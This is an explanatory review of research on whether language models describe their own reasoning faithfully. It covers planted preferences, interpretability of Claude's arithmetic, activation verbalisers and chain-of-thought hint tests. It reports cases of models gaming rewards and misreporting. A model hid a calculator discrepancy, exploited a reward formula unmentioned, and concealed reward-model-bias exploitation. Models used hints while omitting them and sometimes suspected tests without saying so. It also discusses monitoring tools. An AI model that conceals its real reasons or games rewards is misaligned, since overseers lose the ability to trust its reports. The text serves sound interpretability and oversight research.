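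The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to calculate the weights the models were applying, much as Morris and colleagues did with people. The calculated weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the assigned weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine being Macbeth and say how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The correlation between the reported and calculated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

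This is well short of perfect, but common sense can't explain it, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the same questions of copies that had not been trained on the choices. The copies' answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights that the trained models used. The same kind of comparison showed that the explanation of adding numbers was a guess, but here the trained models described their weights more accurately than the untrained copies did.

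It is less clear whether the models were describing *themselves*. They were playing characters, and "Macbeth likes low ceilings" could be a fact they had learned about Macbeth, even though they had to infer it from choices. The result may therefore tell us little about how a model would describe its own habits when it wasn't playing a character.

### Two routes to a correct report

Betley's models may have described themselves as risk-seeking because they preferred risk, in which case their reports were grounded. But the same training could have separately changed their choices and taught them to output "I am risk-seeking". Removing the preference would then leave the reports unchanged.

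Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, named this problem causal bypassing, because training affects the report without going through the state it describes. Betley and colleagues had already acknowledged that their models' behaviour and self-descriptions might be "two different effects of the same training data". Changing the training and seeing the report change does not show whether the report depends on the state, since the report would change either way. Morris and Plunkett argue that the difference matters for safety, because a memorised self-description may stop being true in a new situation, whereas a report that depends on the model's actual state should change with that state.

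### Behaviour first, accurate reports later

Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which route a report takes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with characters on open models, mainly the Qwen3 family. They again trained the models only on choices, using 100 characters such as Gregor Samsa, who was choosing a washing machine. They tracked two correlations during training. The first, between the weights a model used and the assigned weights, measured how well it had learned to choose. The second, between the weights it reported and those it used, measured how accurate its reports were, although the paper calls this faithfulness.

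| Stage of training (Qwen3-32B) | Choices match assigned weights | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By the first stage, the model had mostly learned how to choose but could hardly describe its preferences. By the second, its choices had improved only slightly and its reports were far more accurate, although nobody had trained it to give reports. Invented weights for one character show what such a change might look like:

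| Attribute | Weight used | Earlier report | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100 | 65 | 75 |
| Price | 30 | −80 | 65 |
| Capacity | −60 | 40 | −60 |
| Water use | −35 | −10 | 20 |
| Length of warranty | 50 | 70 | 25 |

This Gregor likes loud, expensive, small machines. The earlier report correlates at 0.25 with the weights he uses, and wrongly says he wants a cheap machine with plenty of room. The later report correlates at 0.83, and its only serious mistake is about water.

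Accurate reporting also depended on model size. Five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose about equally well, but only the largest began to report the new preferences. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, a result that Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain.

They suspected that accurate reports depend on where in the network the preferences are. A network processes text layer by layer, so a late layer can influence the choice between two washing machines but may come after the layers that put preferences into words. To test this, they removed the adapter from more and more layers and checked when the model's choices and reports changed. The changes came five or six layers earlier in the version with accurate reports than in the version with inaccurate ones.

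A second experiment tested the idea more directly. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and when the researchers trained all of them, it could not report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became markedly more accurate. Training fewer parameters does not alone explain the improvement, because training only later layers never produced comparable accuracy. Wang, Engels and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained a model on inputs and outputs of the function 3*x* + 2, which they had given a meaningless code name. The model could hardly identify the function after training with an adapter on every layer, but usually could when the adapter was on a single early layer. They thought the larger adapter had probably overfitted the training examples, a different explanation that could also apply to some of the Qwen results.

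### Do choices and reports share a cause?

If a model's preferences cause both its choices and its reports, the same parts of the network should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 32 new characters. For each character, they trained two small adapters on the same choices, one on top of the 1,000-step model and one on top of the 3,000-step model. They kept only the pairs in which both adapters chose well, but the adapter on the 1,000-step model gave inaccurate reports and the one on the 3,000-step model gave very accurate reports. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports.

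To compare two lists of contributions, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks and 0 when the two lists are unrelated:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (length of first list × length of second list)

Here the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose an adapter's three parts contribute 4, 1 and 0 to its choices. If they contribute 3, 2 and 0 to its reports, the similarity is 14 / (√17 × √13), or 0.94. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 4 to its reports, the similarity is 1/17, or 0.06.

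The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate adapters, the parts that mattered most for both choices and reports were in layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reports also relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49. The inaccurate models seem to have made choices using a set of preferences that they did not use when answering questions.

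These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened. They ranked an adapter's parts by importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and tested the adapter on the other task. With accurate adapters, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full adapter's effect. This is good evidence that the accurate reports are at least partly grounded, because if the models had learned to choose and to describe their choices separately, the parts that mattered for one task should have been little use for the other.

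The comparison is still confounded, because all the accurate adapters belonged to the 3,000-step model and all the inaccurate ones to the 1,000-step model. Some of the difference in similarity could therefore come from the extra training rather than from accuracy. Within the 1,000-step model, characters with more accurate reports did have higher similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.2. The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, so a low score does not show that a particular model's reports are wrong. They could be right through what the researchers call correct confabulation.

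The delay may not be general. It did not appear in Gemma 4, another family of open models, where reports either improved along with choices or stayed inaccurate. Accuracy also did not drop as sharply early on when Qwen3-32B could write out its reasoning before it answered. The finding about where the preferences are located has more support, because the Gemma model with accurate reports also had them in earlier layers.

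Even a grounded report of this kind doesn't require the model to observe its decision as it happens, because the same stored preferences may influence both the choice and the report.

### Are traits easier to report than procedures?

A comment on *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* proposes that a model can learn a rule either as a trait of the character it plays or as a pattern-matching habit unconnected to that character. A model trained to choose the riskier lottery may learn the rule as a trait, since a risk-seeking person would make that choice and such people are common in the training text. No familiar type of person turns Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them, so a model may learn that rule only as a habit. We would therefore expect models to report the lottery rule but not the Greek-letter rule.

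The results fit this idea, but the experiments also differed in other ways:

| Planted rule | Model | What the question supplied | Were the reports right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take risks | Gemma 2 9B | the words "risk" and "safety" | almost always |
| Weigh five attributes | GPT-4o | the five attributes | moderately |
| Weigh five attributes | Qwen3-14B, all layers trained | the five attributes | no |
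| Weigh five attributes | Qwen3-32B, after long training | the five attributes | mostly |
| Subtract one number from the other | Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b | no candidate rules | no |
| Avoid five ingredients | Llama 3.1 8B | no ingredients | rarely |

Model size explains some of the pattern. The models that failed to report the subtraction were small, and models of similar size also failed to report preference weights, which larger models can report. But a 9-billion-parameter model did report that it was risk-seeking, so among small models, a trait with a common name seems easier to report than a set of weights.

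The questions differed as well. The question "risk or safety?" includes the answer, so the model only has to pick it. Ericsson and Simon warned against such leading questions. The models in the subtraction study had to come up with the rule themselves. But even when Sherburn and colleagues let their fine-tuned GPT-3 choose between a correct rule and an incorrect one, it did no better than guessing on about half the rules.

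A model may not be able to describe a behaviour it was trained to have, even when that behaviour has a familiar name. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted many behaviours that are easy to put into words, such as always buying the cheapest home or playing down fire risks. They then asked open questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. Without extra training in reporting, Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters described the planted behaviour less than 10% of the time.

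A model can also report a rule that no existing word describes. There is no word for someone who likes loud, expensive, small washing machines, yet large models can report such preferences fairly well. A model can also learn to identify a procedure, such as the function 3*x* + 2, from examples. Unlike the subtraction, both rules were attached to a name during training, either a character's name or a code name, so a later question could bring up what the model had learned by mentioning that name.

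Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training a trait and a procedure into the same large model, giving each a code name, and asking about both in the same way. For example, they could ask the subtraction model to choose between adding, subtracting and multiplying, and the risk model to choose between three attitudes to risk. A copy without this training would need to answer the same questions, to show how many right answers could come from guessing.

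## What appears when a model's explanation is set beside its internal mechanism?

When researchers plant a rule in a model, they know what a correct explanation would contain. But for most tasks, such as adding numbers or finding a rhyme, models use methods that nobody planted. To check a model's account of one of these methods, researchers have to discover the method themselves. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by working out from a network's parameters and activations how it produces its output.

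### From neurons to attribution graphs

A network's smallest working part is a neuron, which outputs a single number. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a second network to re-express the neurons' outputs as *features*. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. A *circuit* is a group of neurons or features that carry out a task together.

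An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the features that are active on one prompt and of their effects on each other and on the output. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how to draw one. In a companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024:

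1. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the original model's neurons.
2. They ran a prompt through it and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and dropped the minor contributions.
4. They grouped features with related meanings by hand and labelled the groups.
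5. They went back to the original model, weakened or replaced a group of features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

For example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with *Austin*. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce *Austin*. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered *Sacramento*, so it had not simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. An explanation that mentioned only one would be incomplete.

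### How Claude added 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths running side by side:

| Stage | Path for the rough size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What the features detect in the numbers | one is near 36, the other near 60 | one ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| What they imply about the sum | it is near 92 | it ends in 5 |

The network then combines the two results to get the right answer, 95, which is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

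The path for the last digit works like a memorised single-digit addition table, which many people also have. But the method children learn at school doesn't include a rough estimate, and neither of the model's paths carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

The researchers then had the model give the sum in one word and asked it to explain briefly how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found that it had used the same features as before.

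The reply is plausible but mostly unfaithful. One part is correct, since the network did combine the 6 with the 9 to find the last digit. But that part may not have come from the network's own processing, because the same step appears in any arithmetic textbook.

The model's answers alone would not easily have exposed the problem. The school method and the model's method both give 95, and they can also produce the same mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry will write 85, and so will a model whose rough estimate is ten too low. A large collection of mistakes might still distinguish the two methods, because a rough estimate can go wrong on any sum, including those like 31 + 54 that require no carrying.

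Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in how the model learned the two abilities. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until its answers were correct. That process did not require its method to match the explanations.

One could argue that the model took "How did you get that?" as a request for a method that justifies the answer. A teacher who asks this about a sum usually wants to hear about carrying. On this reading, the model correctly explained how to add and was not reporting on itself. The model did write that it had added and carried, and the past tense suggests a report, but people also talk like that when they explain a sum at a blackboard.

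The defence is hard to dismiss from one exchange. Like some of the questions that Ericsson and Simon criticised, the question put to the model does not make clear whether it asks for a memory. A fairer question would ask what happened inside the network, mention that this might differ from the school method, and allow "I don't know" as an answer. If the model still described carrying, the defence would fail. Either way, a user who took the original reply as a report of what happened would be wrong.

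The model also uses its own method outside prompts that look like sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the last digit comes from 9 + 9 = 18. This is the kind of common mechanism that Davies required for tacit knowledge. The model seems to have a rule for last digits that guides it in many contexts, but it described a different procedure.

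### When there is no single rule to state

Claude's method for 36 + 59 can be set out in a small table. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a messier process when they looked at individual neurons in four open models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. They gave the models short arithmetic problems, such as 226 − 68, and had them answer at once.

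To find which components mattered, they replaced the activations of one component at a time with those it had produced for a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. No single neuron settles the answer, but their small contributions add up. In this invented example for 226 − 68, each pattern adds one point to the answers it favours:

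| Pattern | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both numbers are even, so the result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The last digits are 6 and 8, so the result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is between 152 and 162 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Together, the patterns produce the correct answer, 158, although none is enough to determine it alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb with no overall procedure.

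The researchers tested the idea by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one kind of pattern, accuracy on the sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. They also tested sums individually. Switching off neurons for the patterns that should apply to a sum lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for patterns that did not apply. The researchers could therefore predict which neurons a sum depended on just from the numbers in it, which is good evidence that the model uses these patterns to get its answers.

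This evidence has two limitations. The researchers could sort 91% of the important neurons into types, but they had chosen the types by looking for patterns that people would recognise, so they may have imposed some human order on the network. Llama 3 also reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. The school method would be easier to carry out in a model that reads digits one at a time, so such a model might use it.

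If someone asks one of these models how it arrived at 158, a good explanation would be that it combined many partial clues about the size and digits of the result, and that no step guaranteed the answer. It would be false to say that it borrowed from the tens, and a list of every neuron that contributed would be faithful but useless, because the researchers examined 3,200 important neurons for subtraction alone.

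That reply is vague, but it's faithful at its level of detail. It also includes a warning to check the result, which a tidy story about borrowing would lack. A longer version could list the clues that mattered most for this sum, and researchers could check the list by removing the corresponding neurons.

### Translating activations into words

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that produces ordinary prose instead. It consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

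- The *verbaliser* receives an activation from one point in a text, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
- The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

Anthropic describes this as a round trip from activation to text and back. Training rewards the pair for making the end of the trip resemble the beginning:

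loss = average of (original activation − reconstructed activation)²
variance explained = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.15, the descriptions explain 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 70% of the variance. The trained pairs explained between 60% and 80%.

The training never rewards a description for being true. The hope is that an inaccurate description of the activation will lead to a worse reconstruction. But the two networks could also develop a private code that the reconstructor can decode and a human reader can't. The researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

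The verbaliser's prose sounds sensible because of how it was trained. Without preparation it wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by another Claude model, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The verbaliser kept the style of those summaries, so its fluency is no more evidence of truth than the fluency of a self-explanation is.

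A verbaliser's description also isn't a self-explanation, even though the verbaliser began as a copy of the model. Its input is one activation, not the conversation, and it isn't prompted to justify an answer.

### Beliefs that the model did not voice

Researchers have mainly used these descriptions to look for information that is in a model's activations but not in its output. They often call such information a "belief", which here means only that the activations carry it and that it may affect what the model does.

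Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, or another foreign language, to a message written in English. In one such conversation, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not change the language of the reply. The researchers suspected that faulty training data had taught the model to guess a user's "real" native language. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This is an unusually good check because the training data exists independently of the tool that led them to it.

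In another case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and asked it to use a calculator tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends in 91" active while the model was still reading the problem. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

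The reconstructor allows a more direct test. Researchers can edit a description, convert the original and edited versions back into activations, and add the difference to the running model. They first tried this on a couplet that the model normally ends with *rabbit*. When they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and its carrots to cheese, the model ended the line with *mouse* or *house* instead, but only about half the time. One objection is that any text about mice would make the word *mouse* more likely.

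A second experiment avoids the objection. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, without adding anything about odd numbers, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. The information about the reward therefore seems to have helped cause the answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

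A model's suspicion that it is being tested is the hardest case to check. In one safety evaluation, researchers give the model information that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, then watch whether it resorts to blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning did not mention that the scenario might be a test. But the verbaliser produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

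Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no direct way to observe what the model suspected, so they changed things that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as suspicious if any of them referred to a test.

- *Tests against real use.* The share of suspicious responses was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Among 50 real programming conversations, the method flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.
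- *Changing the activations.* In all six evaluations tried, adding a pattern associated with being tested made suspicious descriptions more common, and subtracting it made them rarer.
- *More realistic prompts.* Rewriting the prompts to look like ordinary requests lowered the share or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations tried, but several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

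The comparison with real use is weakened by the fact that test questions look different from ordinary requests. The verbaliser may describe an activation as a chemistry exam when it represents only chemistry and multiple choice. Changing the activations while keeping the text the same avoids this problem, but it mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect a pattern researchers have added. It is weaker evidence about whether the pattern was there before.

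The method also missed suspicion that the model voiced. In the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model voiced suspicion, and descriptions taken right beside a voiced suspicion did not mention it. Together, the results make it likely that the model sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. They don't show how often this happens, or whether suspicion is why the model declined to blackmail the engineer.

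A model with a planted secret allows a stricter check, because researchers know what there is to find. Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases, such as by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide the reason. The verbaliser's descriptions often referred to reward-model biases and sometimes named the study. Using these descriptions, an AI agent could identify the hidden motive without seeing the training data.

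But the verbaliser was a copy of the model with the secret, so it may have supplied some of the details from its own parameters instead of reading them from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to uncover the secret, but a verbaliser built from a copy without the secret would be a better test of what a particular activation contained.

### Checking the internal evidence

Researchers never see a model's mechanism directly. They compare the model's explanation with a reconstruction of the mechanism, which can be wrong too, so a mismatch doesn't by itself show that the explanation is false.

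Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs describe the replacement model, not the original. They also take as given the model's attention, meaning which earlier words it draws information from. A graph is therefore better evidence that one path exists than that no others do. Claude might carry a 1 somewhere outside the graph for 36 + 59, though it would have little need to.

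A convincing diagram of a model's mechanism can also be misleading. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found signals that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had made so many comparisons without statistical correction that some were bound to succeed by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, feature-finding methods and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative.

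The best evidence about addition meets this standard fairly well. When researchers swapped one last-digit feature for another, the model's output changed from 1995 to 1998, which a chance pattern would be unlikely to produce. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in output because the way the researchers intervene guarantees that some changes inside the network will agree with the graph.

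A more obvious fault of verbalisers is that they make things up. Given a passage on Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such errors, and further training did not reduce it. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several points in the text. These patterns were found in claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody knows whether they also hold for claims about the model's beliefs, where they matter most.

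High scores on tests of verbalisers can also mislead. One kind of test checks whether the description of an activation reveals the user's occupation, or something else the text implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that simply read the text would probably do well on all of their tests of this kind. They used these tests to compare verbalisers with each other, which is reasonable, but a high score doesn't show that a verbaliser has found anything an ordinary reader would miss. Nisbett and Wilson used observers to make the same point about people.

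Researchers can train a verbaliser to answer questions such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", but this brings back the problem of leading questions, because the question itself suggests an answer. The verbaliser's scores also shift by up to ten percentage points depending on the wording.

Researchers have also become less hopeful of giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to safety work with quicker results, and that complete accounts had proved difficult. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025)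 said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons have an understandable function and that researchers misread the early evidence against this. If so, researchers could study the network itself instead of a replacement model, which would remove one source of error. Even if every neuron had a clear label, they would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combine, as the sums in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* show.

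An incomplete account of a model's mechanism can still refute the model's explanation. To show that Claude misdescribed its addition, researchers need to know only how it found the tens digit of 95. Confirming an explanation is harder, because the untraced parts of the network may contain another cause. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

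Researchers therefore do best to combine methods, since each can settle something that the others leave open:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What it contributes for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Which explanation the model gives, and whether this changes with the question | Whether the explanation is true | The model describes carrying a 1 |
| Behavioural tests | Whether the explanation is accurate over the cases tried, and which changes to the input affect the answer | Which of two mechanisms with the same results is at work | The model adds correctly, which fits carrying and other methods equally well |
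| Internal evidence from reading activations | Which information is present, and which steps the model may have taken | Whether the model uses the information, and what the tools have missed | One path estimates the size and another finds the last digit |
| Internal evidence from changing activations | Whether a particular part helps to cause the answer or the explanation | Whether other parts cause it too | Swapping the same last-digit feature in a citation changes the year as predicted |

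## Is a chain of thought more faithful than an explanation given afterwards?

Claude had already answered 95 when it claimed to have carried a 1, so the claim cannot have helped to produce the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, can help to produce the answer because each token depends on all the text before it. For example, the model can use a number from the second line of its reasoning in a calculation in the fifth.

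*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a user who asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. This text would be the same whether the model needed the written 13 to reach 30 or had the answer from the start, perhaps because the same triangle appeared in its training text, and wrote the steps to fit.

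Ericsson and Simon also preferred having people think aloud to asking them for reports afterwards. But a person who thinks aloud could usually have solved the problem silently, whereas a model may be unable to solve it without writing out its chain of thought.

### Writing as working memory

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model has to do some of its work in text when a task needs a long enough series of steps that build on one another. During a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result that emerges in a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes it down, because the written token then enters the next pass at the first layer. Without writing, the model can therefore carry out only a limited series of such steps. For a longer series, it uses the text as working memory.

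This argument doesn't guarantee that the text is honest or even readable. A model could use ordinary words as a private code, or write down some of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words in the ordinary way, because the models learned language from human writing.

Training also affects how faithful a chain of thought is. When a user asks a chatbot to reason step by step, the training that makes its answers look helpful also shapes that reasoning. Reasoning models get a further stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result. Developers mostly grade the final answer and not the reasoning, so the reasoning is under less pressure to look good.

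### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that reasoning written before an answer can still omit the answer's cause. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the right answer to every example question was in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B for a new question, and when B was wrong, they still wrote detailed reasoning for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and according to Barez and colleagues, the pattern never appeared in the reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers likewise never mentioned the position of the stockings.

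Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the questions alone and damaged the reasoning instead. They had a model with 175 billion parameters write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice collections, and then ran four tests:

- *Truncation.* They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- *Mistakes.* They had a second model write a wrong version of one sentence, and the first model continued from there.
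- *Filler.* They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model as much room to compute but nothing to read.
- *Paraphrase.* They had another model reword the reasoning, which should destroy any code hidden in the wording.

One question said that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so it was using that reasoning to reach its answer.

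Damaging the reasoning did not always change the answer. In the table, a score of 0 means the damage never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the reasoning.

| Task | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
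| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems, but to fewer than 10% of the science questions. Dots did not improve accuracy and paraphrasing hardly reduced it, so where the reasoning helped, it was apparently the content that did the work. (Barez and colleagues cite later studies in which filler did help, particularly after training.)

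On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often after reasoning than the larger model did. In a separate test on addition, larger models also depended less on their reasoning, and all models depended on it less for easier sums. This is probably because a model doesn't need written reasoning if it can get the answer in one step.

These results show how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, not whether that reasoning accurately describes how the model reached the answer. A model might answer a science question internally using the same facts that it then writes down. Its written reasoning would then be accurate even though the answer didn't depend on it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

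### Hints that models use but do not mention

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with a method similar to Turpin's. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises their study and repeats it on other models. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question from one of two standard collections, MMLU (school and professional subjects) or GPQA (graduate-level science).
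2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

There were six kinds of hint. One appealed to a person's opinion and another to consistency with an earlier answer. Three others put the answer in a visual pattern, in the question's metadata or in information about how a program would grade the response. The last offered information that the model ought not to use.

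Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also tested whether more reinforcement learning on correct answers would help, since a model that relies more on its reasoning might reveal more in it. Acknowledgement rose modestly and then levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it used them more but mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

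Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models, with 498 questions and 41,832 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures for the first two models do not hold for reasoning models in general. The type of training predicted the rate better than the number of parameters did.

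Such percentages also depend on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used three automatic methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a person's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, which is hardly better than chance. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come only from how they classified their cases.

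Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints that influenced it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.

### A missing reason or a false one?

Suppose a model switches its answer from A to B when the prompt includes a Stanford professor's preference for B, but its chain of thought doesn't mention the professor. The hint may have fixed the answer at once, so that the written reasoning had no effect on it. Or the hint may have led the model to focus on the evidence for B, and that evidence then produced the answer. In the second case, the chain of thought is incomplete but not false, because the written steps contributed to the answer.

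Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test cannot distinguish these cases. They separated them by mixing prompts and reasoning, for instance by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that the model had written under its influence:

direct effect = P(B | hint, original reasoning) − P(B | no hint, original reasoning)
indirect effect = P(B | no hint, hinted reasoning) − P(B | no hint, original reasoning)

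Here is an invented example:

| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Original | 0.10 |
| Hint | Original | 0.30 |
| No hint | Written under the hint | 0.55 |

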